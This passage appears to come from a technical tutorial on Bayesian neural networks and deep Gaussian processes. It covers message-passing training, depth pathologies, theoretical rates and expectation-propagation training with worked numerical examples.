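For a target of 1, the Kalman-type update is much closer to the exact posterior than PBP's. For a target of −1, its variance is still more accurate than PBP's, but its mean moves too far. This is because the update approximates the ReLU with a straight line, so it assumes that a more negative weight would produce a more negative output, when the ReLU's output actually stops at zero.

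### Message passing in larger networks

The most recent successors to probabilistic backpropagation treat the whole network as a factor graph, whose nodes are the unknowns and the factors that connect them, and pass Gaussian messages along its edges. A message from a factor to a weight summarises what that factor implies about the weight. The 2025 method by Yao and colleagues for spiking neural networks, which communicate in pulses, also works this way.

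Sommerfeld, Helms and Herbrich (2025), in *Approximate Message Passing for Bayesian Neural Networks*, attribute PBP's overconfidence to repeated counting. They give the same explanation for why the posterior in *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation* collapsed to a single point.

They instead store one combined message per batch. When training returns to a batch, the algorithm divides that batch's old message out of the posterior and later multiplies the new one in. Dividing out the old message is the removal step of expectation propagation, applied to a batch. On the year dataset, batches of 1,000 points would cut storage from 68 gigabytes to about 68 megabytes, plus the separate messages for the batch in use.

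The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a convolutional network with about 890,000 parameters. The comparison methods were AdamW, a standard gradient optimiser, and IVON, a variational method designed for large networks. Each method trained the network for 25 passes over the training data. The log likelihood here is the average log probability of the correct class, and the calibration error is the average gap between predicted confidence and accuracy.

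| Method | Accuracy | Log likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.3% | −1.736 | 0.046 |
| IVON | 77.2% | −1.316 | 0.035 |
| Message passing | 77.3% | −0.997 | 0.029 |

Message passing gave the best probabilities at almost the same accuracy. The accuracies are low for this dataset, probably because the software did not yet support the residual connections and normalisation layers of modern image networks. The comparison also leaves out deep ensembles, the usual strong baseline for uncertainty.

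In a smaller experiment, Sommerfeld and colleagues trained 100 networks on part of a sine curve and counted how often the true curve lay within the predicted range outside the training interval. One standard deviation should cover 68% of cases, but it covered 61% to the left of the interval and 36% to the right. Two standard deviations should cover 95%, but covered 86% and 68%. They call this reasonably well calibrated, but the predicted ranges were much too narrow on the right, so counting each data point once does not by itself remove overconfidence in extrapolation.

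The largest network they trained was fully connected and had 5.6 million parameters. Training is up to a hundred times slower than ordinary training with AdamW, and memory use grows with both the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. IVON, a variational inference method, has trained larger models, up to the size of the language model GPT-2, with about as much computation as ordinary training.

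*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues, 2026) removes another weakness of expectation propagation (EP). EP divides the new posterior by the cavity distribution, which gives a factor with negative precision whenever the posterior is wider than the cavity. In the ReLU example above, PBP's update widens the variance from 1 to 1.04, so dividing out the prior would leave a precision of −0.04. DMA approximates the message directly, without dividing, so the message's variance is always positive. Each training example then needs one forward and one backward sweep.

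The forward sweep uses the same formulas as PBP for the mean and variance of a product. The backward sweep is harder because it has to infer a weight by dividing a product by the other input, and the ratio of two Gaussians has no finite mean. DMA instead treats the logarithms of their absolute values as Gaussian and subtracts them. Herbrich and colleagues prove that the error of this step shrinks with $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the smaller of the two inputs' ratios of mean to standard deviation. The guarantee holds only for $r \geq 2$, so it does not cover quantities whose sign is still uncertain, such as most weights early in training.

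DMA also needs a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. With an ordinary ReLU, an output of zero could come from any negative input, so the backward message cannot be normalised.

Its experiments are much smaller than those on CIFAR-10. In a regression task with one input and 200 points, the true function was drawn from the model's own prior, and the networks had two hidden layers of six and five units. Outside the training range, DMA had a median log likelihood of −0.80 over 20 runs, compared with −4.05 for AdamW. AdamW is a weak baseline here because it doesn't estimate uncertainty about the function. A Laplace approximation with independent weights had about the same calibration error as DMA. The largest DMA network had 1,932 weights and trained in 0.72 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for Adam, a gradient optimiser similar to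 AdamW.

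## Setting up a deep Gaussian process

The networks in the last two sections have fixed activation functions and uncertain weights, whereas a deep GP treats the functions themselves as uncertain. *Deep Gaussian Processes* (Damianou and Lawrence, 2013) introduced the model in its usual form.

The mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, shows why a deep GP can be useful. An underpowered car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. The value function at each position and velocity is roughly minus the number of steps the car still needs. A car that is just fast enough drives straight up, but a slightly slower one rolls back and needs another swing, so the value function has a cliff between two smoother regions. Bui and colleagues fitted this function from a small number of noisy evaluations. A GP with a squared exponential kernel had great difficulty with the cliff,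 but a deep GP with only two layers handled it well.

### The model, layer by layer

Write $h_{0,n} = x_n$ for the features of case n. A deep GP with L layers computes

$$h_{i,n} = f_i(h_{i-1,n}) + \varepsilon_{i,n} \quad (i = 1, \dots, L-1), \qquad y_n = f_L(h_{L-1,n}) + \varepsilon_{L,n},$$

where the noise in layer i has variance $\sigma_i^2$. If layer i has D units, $f_i$ consists of D separate functions, each with its own zero-mean GP prior. With L = 1, the model is ordinary GP regression. Bui and colleagues' model of the mountain car has L = 2 and two hidden units, so it contains three unknown functions. Two of them map position and velocity to the hidden units, and the third maps the hidden units to the value.

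*Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* (Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues, 2014) describes a deep GP as a neural network in which infinitely wide hidden layers alternate with narrow ones. Each GP supplies an infinitely wide layer, and the D values passed on form the narrow layer after it.

### Why a composition of GPs is not a GP

If the first layer's function $h$ were known, the outputs of a two-layer model would be jointly Gaussian, with covariance $k(h(x), h(x'))$ between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. But $h$ is unknown, so the prior averages over many possible $h$, each with a different covariance matrix, and the resulting mixture of Gaussians is not itself Gaussian.

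The slope of a smooth GP at any input is Gaussian, and the fourth moment of a zero-mean Gaussian is three times its squared variance. With one input, one hidden unit and no noise, the slope of the two-layer model is $f_2'(h) \cdot f_1'(x)$, a product of two independent Gaussians, so its fourth moment is 3 × 3 = 9 times its squared variance. The two-layer model is therefore not a GP. Small slopes and very large slopes are both more common than under a GP with the same slope variance, so a typical function is nearly flat in some regions and steep in others.

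With the squared exponential kernel, the value at any single input is still exactly Gaussian before any data are observed, because the prior variance is the same wherever h(x) falls. Only the joint distribution of several values differs from a GP's. After data are observed, the prediction at a single input is generally not Gaussian either.

The mountain car's cliff shows what this adds. Under a single GP with prior variance 1 and length-scale 1, the values at two states 0.1 apart on opposite sides of the cliff have a correlation of $\exp(-0.005) = 0.995$. Their difference therefore has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, which makes a drop of 2 a 20-standard-deviation event. A length-scale of 0.05 would make the drop plausible, but it would apply everywhere, including on the plateaus. There, the value at a state 0.2 away from the nearest training point would have a correlation of only 0.0003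 with the value at that point, so the prediction would fall back to the prior mean.

In a deep GP, the first layer can warp the input space by stretching the region around the cliff and leaving the plateaus unchanged. The layers' slopes multiply, so two layers with slopes of about 4.5 each produce a slope of about 20. Relative to its peak, the prior density is about $e^{-20}$ for two slopes of 4.5 standard deviations and $e^{-200}$ for one of 20. Fitting the length-scales can make the cliff even more probable. In the fitted mountain-car model, the two first-layer functions were fairly simple, and each accounted for a different part of the input space.

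Damianou and Lawrence tested deep GPs on artificial data. They passed 120 equally spaced inputs through two GPs in turn, kept 25 points for training and hid the intermediate values from the model. In ten repetitions, a deep GP with one more layer than the true process predicted the remaining points better than a single GP. The test favoured the deep GP because the data came from a composition of GPs.

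### Choosing layers, units and kernels

Most published models have few layers. Damianou and Lawrence chose the number of layers by comparing a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. On 150 images of handwritten digits, the bound rose with every added layer up to five, the most they tried. The number of images whose nearest neighbour in the learned representation showed a different digit fell from five to one. That experiment compressed images rather than predicting a target, and the bound can also change with depth because it becomes tighter or looser. For regression, it is sensible to start with two layers and add more only if held-out scores improve. *Continuous-depth Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) still describes deeper models as significantly harder to train.

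Hidden layers usually have as many units as there are input features, according to Sáez-Maldonado, Maroñas and Hernández-Lobato (2026) in *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization*. A single hidden unit is usually too few. Bui and colleagues note that such models, known as warped GPs, often perform much like an ordinary GP, probably because the single unit is a bottleneck. A very wide layer also makes the model more like an ordinary GP, as described in the background section.

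The kernel can remove unneeded units. Damianou and Lawrence use a squared exponential kernel with a separate weight $w_q$ for each of its Q inputs:

$$k(h, h') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q (h_q - h'_q)^2\Big).$$

If training drives $w_q$ to zero, the next layer ignores unit q. This technique is called automatic relevance determination. On artificial data from a three-level stack of GPs, it recovered the correct number of units in every hidden layer.

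The length-scales of later layers are hard to interpret on their own. Doubling both the hidden values and the next layer's length-scale leaves the predictions unchanged, so only their ratio matters. A long length-scale in the last layer therefore does not mean that the whole function is smooth. The expectation propagation method used for training, described in the next section, restricts the choice of kernel because it needs certain averages over the kernel in closed form.

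### Inducing points and the cost of depth

Each GP in the model needs its own set of M inducing points, and M can differ from one GP to another. In the first layer, the inducing points are located at ordinary input values, such as positions and velocities. In later layers, they are located at hidden values. The space of hidden values changes as the earlier layers train, so training has to move the inducing points with it.

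One pass over the data takes on the order of $NLM^2$ operations, so computation grows linearly with the number of layers $L$ and quadratically with the number of inducing points $M$. Going from 100 to 200 inducing points in a single GP therefore takes as much computation as going from one layer to four with 100 points each. Bui and colleagues conclude that adding layers can make a sparse model more flexible with less computation than adding inducing points. In the mountain car problem, for example, a single GP needs many inducing points to follow the cliff, while a GP on a warped input space needs fewer.

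However, the formula leaves out the width. The $NM^2$ computation is for each GP, and a layer with D units contains D of them. With 13 features and 13 hidden units, a two-layer model has 14 GPs. For the same computation, a single GP could have $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$ times as many inducing points, or 374 instead of 100. Sharing the kernel and the inducing locations within a layer removes some of the extra computation. A fair test of whether depth helps should therefore give the single GP a larger M.

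### Noise between layers

Noise in a hidden layer makes the noise in the output depend on the input. For small hidden noise in a model with two layers and one hidden unit, the output's noise variance is approximately

$$f_2'(h)^2\, \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2.$$

Suppose both noise levels have a standard deviation of 0.1. The output noise then has a standard deviation of 0.10 where the second layer has a slope of 0.2, and 0.32 where the slope is 3. A deep GP can thus give wider error bars in steep regions, which an ordinary GP with one noise level cannot do. Wu and colleagues' network results suggest that this can affect test scores.

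Some descriptions of deep GPs have no separate noise term for the hidden layers. They can still describe the same model, because the layer's kernel can absorb the noise, as *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anyone comparing two implementations needs to know whether each kernel includes the noise.

### What goes wrong in very deep models

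Duvenaud and colleagues found that functions from a deep GP prior degenerate as layers accumulate. Consider one input, one unit per layer and no noise. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole function is the product of the slopes of its layers:

$$\frac{df}{dx} = \prod_{i=1}^{L} f_i'(h_{i-1}), \qquad f_i' \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(0, \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\ell^2}\Big),$$

where ℓ is the length-scale. Duvenaud and colleagues choose $\sigma_f^2/\ell^2 = \pi/2$, which makes the average absolute slope exactly 1 at every depth. The typical slope still shrinks, because the average of the logarithm is negative:

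$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log |f_i'|\big] = \log\frac{\sigma_f}{\ell} - \frac{\gamma + \log 2}{2} = -0.41,$$

with γ = 0.577, Euler's constant. (The paper prints twice this general expression, which is the value for the squared slope.) Each layer thus multiplies the typical slope by $e^{-0.41} = 0.66$.

| Layers | Average absolute slope | Typical slope (geometric mean) | Share of inputs with slope below 0.1 |
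|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 6% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.017 | 67% |

The average stays at 1 only because a few slopes are very large. The function is nearly flat almost everywhere, with rare sudden jumps. Raising the ratio $\sigma_f/\ell$ from 1.25 to 1.89 keeps the typical slope constant, but it also raises the average slope after ten layers to about 60.

If a layer maps two inputs to the same hidden value, no later layer can separate them. *Deep learning with differential Gaussian process flows* (2018) describes how the covariance matrix acquires repeated rows and columns as inputs merge.

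With several units per layer, the slope becomes a matrix of partial derivatives, and the matrix for the whole model is a product of independent Gaussian matrices. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound. With two inputs and two units in every layer, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest roughly doubles with each layer in the long run, so it is around a thousand after ten layers. The output then changes noticeably along only one input direction. For the mountain car, such a model could respond to one combination of position and velocity at each state but hardly to any other.

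Duvenaud and colleagues simulated models with five units per layer and found that stretching in one direction usually dominated after six layers. With more than 100 units per layer, the stretching in different directions stayed comparable for hundreds of layers. The pathology therefore affects deep, narrow models and is mild in the two- or three-layer models that most people train.

### How much depth can matter

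Dunlop, Girolami and colleagues (2017), in *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?*, treat the layers as steps of a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. They ask how fast the chain forgets its starting point, which here is the input. For two inputs x and x′, D units per layer and the squared exponential kernel, a short calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x) - h_i(x')|^2 \;\le\; \frac{D\,\sigma_f^2}{\ell^2}\; \mathbb{E}\,|h_{i-1}(x) - h_{i-1}(x')|^2.$$

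For two hidden values a distance $r$ apart, the difference in each unit of the next layer has variance $2\sigma_f^2\big(1 - e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\big)$, which is at most $\sigma_f^2 r^2/\ell^2$. With $D$ units per layer, each layer therefore multiplies the expected squared distance by at most $D\sigma_f^2/\ell^2$. If this factor is below 1, the distance between any two outputs shrinks to zero as layers are added, and the function becomes constant with probability 1. With two units, $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\ell = 2$, the factor is 0.5, so ten layers reduce the expected squared distance at least a thousandfold.

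This condition guarantees collapse, but collapse can also occur when the condition isn't met. *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* (2026) establishes a sharp threshold by averaging logarithms, as with the slopes above. The function collapses if $\sigma_f^2/\ell^2$ is below the value in the last column.

| Units per layer | Condition of Dunlop and colleagues | Sharp threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.56 |
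| 2 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Above the threshold, the distance between two outputs settles into a fixed distribution instead of vanishing. This distribution does not depend on how far apart the inputs were, so the outputs for two nearby inputs differ as much as those for two distant ones. Very deep models of this kind are therefore of little use on either side of the threshold.

Dunlop and colleagues also analyse a different kind of deep GP, in which each layer sets the local length-scale of the next. Its distribution approaches a limit exponentially fast as layers are added, without the function becoming constant. After a certain depth, further layers change almost nothing. They think this explains why so many papers use only a few layers.

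### Skip connections and identity mean functions

Duvenaud and colleagues' remedy is to feed the original input to every layer, so that $h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}, x)$. In one dimension, the slope $s_i$ after layer i is then

$$s_i = a_i\, s_{i-1} + b_i,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's slopes with respect to the hidden value and the input. The term $b_i$ supplies a fresh slope at every layer, so the product can no longer drag the total to zero. With the settings of the slope table, at most 6% of inputs have a slope below 0.1 at any depth, compared with 67% after ten ordinary layers. Simulated models with five units per layer still responded to several directions after 50 layers.

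Dunlop and colleagues showed only that their proof of collapse fails for such models. Perlino and colleagues have since proved that collapse does not occur, and that the outputs at two different inputs remain distinguishable at a positive fraction of all depths. They also show that observing some hidden values directly can have a similar effect to a skip connection. Hidden values can be observed when the layers represent real quantities, such as the outputs of a fast simulator and a slow one.

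The other remedy changes the prior mean. *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference* (Salimbeni and Deisenroth, 2017) gives each hidden layer the identity as its mean function, so that $f_i(h) = h + g_i(h)$, where $g_i$ has a zero-mean GP prior. If a hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs, a linear projection onto the inputs' main directions of variation replaces the identity. Each layer then has slope $1 + g_i'$. If $g_i'$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical slope after ten layers is 0.95. With the standard deviation of 1.25 from the slope table, it is about 0.3, compared with 0.017 for a zero mean. *Thin and Deep Gaussian Processes* (2023) confirms the effect in samples of the prior covariance. With zero means, all points become highly correlated as layers accumulate, and a linear mean prevents this.

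Software now uses identity means by default, even for two-layer models, where the pathology hardly matters. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues argue that identity means help these models by giving variational training a better starting point. On eight real datasets, a zero-mean model initialized to imitate the identity performed about as well as one with an identity mean, and sometimes better. With good initial settings, users of a shallow model can therefore choose the mean function based on what they believe about the data.

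### What theory says in favour of depth

The strongest theoretical results concern functions that are themselves compositions. A house price, for example, might depend on a single score to which each feature contributes separately:

$$f(x) = h\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_j)\Big).$$

Statisticians measure a prior by how fast its posterior concentrates around the true function. A rate of $n^{-1/3}$ means that, with n observations, nearly all the posterior probability lies within a distance of order $n^{-1/3}$ of the truth. If h and all the $g_j$ are Lipschitz (their slopes are bounded), no method can achieve a rate faster than $n^{-1/3}$ in the worst case. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, prove that no zero-mean GP can achieve a rate faster than $n^{-(2+d)/(4+4d)}$, whatever its kernel. For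 GPs built from wavelets, which are localised waves, they prove that the best possible rate is much slower.

The differences are easier to judge as the amount of extra data needed to halve the error. With ten features, ignoring logarithmic factors, the rates imply:

| Prior | Best possible rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable deep GP | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| Any single GP | $n^{-0.27}$ | at least 13 times as much |
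| Single GP built from wavelets | $n^{-1/12}$ | at least 4,096 times as much |

This is because the posterior mean of a GP with a fixed kernel is a linear function of the observed targets. Giordano and colleagues construct many functions of the above form that have nothing in common, only one of which is the truth. A linear method applies the same weights to the targets whichever function is true, so it cannot adapt to the true function after seeing them. A deep GP's posterior mean is not linear in the targets, so this limit does not apply. The gap also affects error bars. A single GP's credible region for the whole function must either be much wider than necessary or miss the truth.

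The theorem concerns only the worst function in the class and large n, and the kernel may depend on n but not on the observed targets. It shows no gap with one or two features, so it does not explain the mountain car example, which has two. Giordano and colleagues cite other results closer to that case, which show that GPs also learn at a suboptimal rate when a function is much rougher in some places than in others.

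*Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) derives the deep GP's rate for general compositions. The rate depends on how many variables each component function uses, not on the total number of features. For a function of five features built from Lipschitz components that each use only three variables, the rate is $n^{-1/5}$, compared with $n^{-1/7}$ for an arbitrary Lipschitz function of five features. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data instead of 128.

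In practice, people do not train deep GPs with Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber's prior. It first assigns probabilities to all possible composition structures and heavily penalizes large ones. It then restricts each GP to functions close to a class with a known smoothness bound, because unrestricted compositions can behave wildly. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise of known variance. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber call the analysis a proof of concept and name the number of possible structures and the restriction on the GPs as the main obstacles to computation.

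*Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes* (2024) comes closer to practice by replacing the explicit choice of variables with a prior on the inverse length-scales that favours values near zero but allows large ones. As with automatic relevance determination, a value near zero switches a variable off. According to *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024), this prior also achieves the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors, without advance knowledge of the structure or the smoothness. The result applies to a modified posterior that raises the likelihood to a power below 1.

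All these guarantees apply to the exact posterior or to an exact modified posterior. In practice, users of deep GPs approximate the posterior by expectation propagation, variational inference or sampling, and the approximation can lose the advantage. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether depth helps on a given dataset.

### How deep kernel learning differs

Deep kernel learning also warps the inputs before applying a GP, but it does so with an ordinary neural network $g_\theta$:

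$$k_\theta(x, x') = k\big(g_\theta(x), g_\theta(x')\big).$$

Users typically train the network weights θ together with the kernel's hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. Once θ is fixed, the model is an ordinary GP, so its predictions are Gaussian and the exact formulas from the background section apply. Duvenaud and colleagues likewise distinguish a GP applied to fixed features, which has a deep kernel, from a deep GP, which has a prior over the features.

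The difference matters most when the data leave the warp uncertain. Suppose the mountain-car evaluations include a high value at one position and a low value at another, with no evaluations between them. The cliff could be anywhere in the gap. An exact deep GP posterior averages over warps that put the cliff in different places, so the prediction in the middle can have two peaks, one for each plateau. Deep kernel learning selects a single warp and predicts a single Gaussian at each state, which omits the uncertainty about where the cliff is.

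Selecting one warp also makes overfitting easier, since a network can have thousands of weights and the marginal likelihood does not average over them. A deep GP has only a few hyperparameters per layer, and its posterior averages over the hidden functions. Deep kernel learning, however, avoids approximating a posterior over hidden layers. The theory above does not show which is better, because Giordano and colleagues state that their lower bound does not cover a GP applied to learned features.

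## Training a deep Gaussian process with expectation propagation

Bui and colleagues make deep GP training feasible with three approximations, each built on the one before. First, they replace the GP in every layer with a sparse model. Second, they replace the separate factor that expectation propagation (EP) keeps for each data point with a single Gaussian factor shared by all data points. Third, they use a forward pass like that of probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) to carry means and variances from one layer to the next.

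### A sparse model in each layer

The sparse model is the fully independent training conditional (FITC). Layer i has M inducing inputs with function values $u_i$. Write $K_i$ for the kernel matrix of the inducing inputs and $k_i$ for the vector of kernel values between them and the layer's input $h_{i-1}$. FITC gives the layer's output the distribution

$$h_i \mid h_{i-1}, u_i \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(k_i^\top K_i^{-1} u_i,\;\; \sigma_i^2 + k(h_{i-1}, h_{i-1}) - k_i^\top K_i^{-1} k_i\big),$$

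independently for each data point. The mean interpolates between the inducing values. The variance consists of the layer's noise and the part of the prior variance that the inducing points leave unexplained.

FITC treats this unexplained part as extra noise. If the house-price GP has a length-scale of 20 square metres, a prior variance of 1 and a single inducing point at 100 square metres, the unexplained variance at 120 square metres is $1 - e^{-1} = 0.63$. Two houses of 120 square metres share one function value in the exact model, but FITC gives each its own independent deviation with variance 0.63.

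FITC changes the model, which some statisticians dislike. Bui, Yan and Turner (2016), in *A Unifying Framework for Gaussian Process Pseudo-Point Approximations using Power Expectation Propagation*, point out that the inducing inputs become model parameters that can overfit, and that adding inducing points as data arrive means changing one's assumptions after seeing the data. But they also show that, for a single-layer GP with Gaussian noise, FITC gives exactly the same posterior as running EP to convergence on the original model. Csató and Opper had found this equivalence in 2002, but most researchers overlooked it.

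### One factor for all data points

After this step, the only unknowns are the inducing values u of all layers. Ordinary EP stores one Gaussian factor per data point. Each factor needs a mean and a covariance matrix for the inducing values of every GP, so storage is of order $NLM^2$. With 100 inducing points, one GP needs 5,150 numbers per factor. A two-layer model with two hidden units contains three GPs, so the factors for the 464,000 training points of the year dataset would need 7.2 billion numbers, or 57 gigabytes.

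Bui and colleagues replace all N factors with copies of a single one, g, as in stochastic expectation propagation:

$$q(u) \propto p(u)\, g(u)^N.$$

Multiplying Gaussians adds their natural parameters, which are the precision matrix and the precision times the mean. If the prior has natural parameters $\theta_0$ and g has $\theta_g$, then q and its cavity have

$$\theta = \theta_0 + N\theta_g, \qquad \theta^{\setminus 1} = \theta_0 + (N-1)\,\theta_g.$$

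Every data point therefore has the same cavity distribution $q^{\setminus 1}$. Storage falls to order $LM^2$, which is about 124 kilobytes in the example.

Sharing the factor also makes training simpler. EP provides an estimate of the log marginal likelihood, whose negative is called the EP energy. With a shared factor, the estimate becomes

$$\mathcal{F} = (1-N)\,\phi(\theta) + N\,\phi(\theta^{\setminus 1}) - \phi(\theta_0) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log Z_n, \qquad Z_n = \int p(y_n \mid x_n, u)\, q^{\setminus 1}(u)\, du.$$

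Here $\phi$ is the log normaliser of a Gaussian. For mean $m$ and covariance $V$, it equals $\tfrac12 \log|V| + \tfrac12 m^\top V^{-1} m$ up to a constant. The term $Z_n$ is the predictive density of the target $y_n$ under the cavity distribution.

Hernández-Lobato's *Approximate EP for Deep Gaussian Processes* describes the task with separate factors as a maximisation over q with a minimisation over the factors inside it. This requires a double loop that is too slow in practice. With a shared factor, choosing g fixes q, so there is no inner minimisation, and an ordinary optimiser can maximise $\mathcal{F}$ directly over g, the inducing inputs and the kernel hyperparameters at the same time.

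Only the last term of $\mathcal{F}$ involves the data, and it is a sum over data points. Computing it on a random batch $B$ and multiplying by $N/|B|$ gives an unbiased estimate of the full sum, so each training step needs only a small batch.

### What the shared factor loses

A shared factor describes the average effect of a data point, so the cavity leaves out one average point instead of the specific point being processed. This matters little if the data points have similar effects. *Stochastic Expectation Propagation* tested a case where the effects differ, classifying handwritten digits as odd or even. A 5 and a 9 are both odd but provide different information about the classifier. One shared factor was only slightly better than assumed density filtering (ADF) by the end of training, although it was still improving. Using one factor per digit came close to full EP while storing 10 factors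 instead of 10,000.

*Stochastic Expectation Propagation* found that, in PBP networks, sharing the factor worked almost as well as full EP and saved 65 gigabytes of memory on the year data. But both versions had a log-likelihood of about −3.92 on that data, 0.32 nats below what a constant error bar would give at their RMSE of about 8.92. The original PBP, which counts data repeatedly, matched its own constant-bar benchmark. Counting each point once therefore does not guarantee well-scaled error bars when the moments are approximate.

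Another drawback of maximising $\mathcal{F}$ directly is that it averages moments. Multiplying the cavity by the likelihood of each data point gives N distributions, and at the optimum the first and second moments of q equal the averages of these distributions' moments. EP instead combines natural parameters, which Bui and colleagues call arguably more sensible but less tractable.

A model with a single unknown value u shows the difference. The prior is N(0, 1), the noise variance is 0.25, and the two observations of u are 1 and 0. The exact posterior has mean 0.44 and variance 0.11. EP and the updates of stochastic EP both find it. Direct optimisation finds the right mean but a variance of 0.25, because averaging the moments includes the difference between the observations in the uncertainty about u. It would find the exact posterior if both observations were 0.5.

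The error does not disappear with more data. For 100 observations centred on zero with a variance of 0.25, the exact posterior variance is 0.0025, but direct optimisation gives 0.027. If the noise variance is also optimised, $\mathcal{F}$ is highest when the noise is zero and q has a variance of 0.25. All the scatter is then treated as uncertainty about u. The predictive variance is still about 0.25, so the mistake would not show up in test scores, but it would matter to someone who uses the function's uncertainty to choose the next experiment.

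An earlier version of the method, described in *Training Deep Gaussian Processes using Stochastic Expectation Propagation and Probabilistic Backpropagation* (Bui, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2015), used stochastic EP updates instead. Each update matched moments with PBP's formulas, using a mean vector and covariance matrix in place of a single mean and variance, and then moved g a small step towards the resulting factor. These updates alternated with gradient steps on the hyperparameters, without waiting for the factor to converge. Bui and colleagues reported in 2016 that direct optimisation performed better, but the published scores are inconclusive. On the five datasets where the two papers clearly use the same target, the 2015 version had the higher log likelihood on four, with both versions using two hidden units and 50 inducing points. However, the 2015 experiments used their own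 random splits and a tuned learning rate, whereas the 2016 experiments used the optimiser's default rate.

### Passing a Gaussian through two layers

The remaining step is to compute $Z_n$. This integral has a closed form with one layer but not with two, because the second GP then receives an uncertain input.

The first layer causes no difficulty, because its input x is known. If the cavity gives the first layer's inducing values mean $m_u$ and covariance $V_u$, the hidden value is exactly Gaussian, with

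$$m_1 = k_1^\top K_1^{-1} m_u, \qquad v_1 = \sigma_1^2 + k(x,x) - k_1^\top K_1^{-1} k_1 + k_1^\top K_1^{-1} V_u K_1^{-1} k_1.$$

The last term of the variance comes from uncertainty about the inducing values.

For any fixed hidden value h, the same formulas give the second layer's output a mean $m_2(h)$ and a variance $v_2(h)$. The laws of total expectation and total variance then average over h:

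$$m_2 = \mathbb{E}_h[m_2(h)], \qquad v_2 = \mathbb{E}_h[v_2(h)] + \mathrm{Var}_h[m_2(h)].$$

The first variance term is the average uncertainty of the second layer. The second term is the uncertainty that comes from the first layer, and it is large where the second layer's function is steep.

Since $m_2(h)$ is a weighted sum of kernel values, these averages need only the expectations of one kernel value and of the product of two. With one hidden unit and the squared exponential kernel, they are

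$$\mathbb{E}[k(h,z)] = \frac{\sigma_f^2\, \ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2 + v_1}} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(m_1 - z)^2}{2(\ell^2 + v_1)}\Big),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[k(h,z)\,k(h,z')] = \frac{\sigma_f^4\, \ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2 + 2v_1}} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(z-z')^2}{4\ell^2} - \frac{(m_1 - \bar z)^2}{\ell^2 + 2v_1}\Big),$$

where $\bar z$ is the midpoint of z and z′. Uncertainty about h makes the kernel wider and lower. With $\sigma_f$ and ℓ both 1, a hidden value known to lie at an inducing point has a kernel value of 1 with it. If the hidden value has a variance of 1 around that point, the expected kernel value is 0.71. Linear and spectral mixture kernels also have closed-form expectations.

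The method then treats the output as Gaussian and sets $Z_n$ to $\mathcal{N}(y_n \mid m_2, v_2)$. For deeper models, it repeats the second step for each layer. It computes the gradients of $\log Z_n$ by applying the chain rule to these formulas, as PBP does for networks. To predict at new inputs, it uses the same forward pass with $q$ in place of the cavity.

### What the Gaussian projection discards

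The method computes the correct mean and variance of each layer's output for the Gaussian input it receives, but the Gaussian it passes on has the wrong shape. Suppose the second layer has learned to compute $h^2$ almost without error, and $h \sim N(0, 1)$. The output then has mean 1 and variance 2, so the method passes on $N(1, 2)$. The true output is never negative, but this Gaussian puts 24% of its probability below zero. It also gives the interval between 0 and 0.1 a probability of 2%, when the true probability is 25%. With a third layer, every later computation would start from this wrong distribution.

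The projection also discards correlations between units, as PBP does in networks. This loses nothing in the first layer, because the input is known and the GPs are independent under q. It can affect the hidden units of models with three or more GP layers, and models with several outputs. Bui and colleagues give formulas for a full covariance matrix, which takes more computation.

In his 2017 Cambridge master's thesis, *Pathologies of Deep Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, Pascual Díaz measured how using a single Gaussian at prediction time affects log likelihood. He trained a deep GP on a noisy step function after removing most of the data on one side. In the removed region, the Gaussian forward pass had a log likelihood of 0.65, while a mixture of sample functions drawn from the same trained model had 0.83. The two methods scored the same on test data similar to the training data.

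A separate limitation is that q is Gaussian. Havasi, Hernández-Lobato and Murillo-Fuentes (2018) found evidence in *Inference in Deep Gaussian Processes using Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that the true posterior over the inducing values is non-Gaussian, so even an exact forward pass would not remove all the error.

### Starting values

$\mathcal{F}$ has many local optima, so the starting values matter. For the first layer, Bui and colleagues run k-means clustering on the training inputs, use the M cluster centres as inducing inputs, and set the length-scales from the median distance between data points. They give the upper layers inducing inputs between −1 and 1 and long length-scales, so these layers begin close to the identity function and the whole model starts out similar to an ordinary sparse GP. If an upper layer were nearly constant at the start, the first layer would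 receive almost no gradient.

According to Pascual Díaz, the authors' later software library, geepee, initializes the inducing inputs in upper layers at evenly spaced points along the diagonal from −1 to 1 in every dimension. The means of the inducing values are also evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and their starting covariance is 0.5 times the identity matrix. The output noise variance starts at 0.01, so the model initially treats variation in the data as signal.

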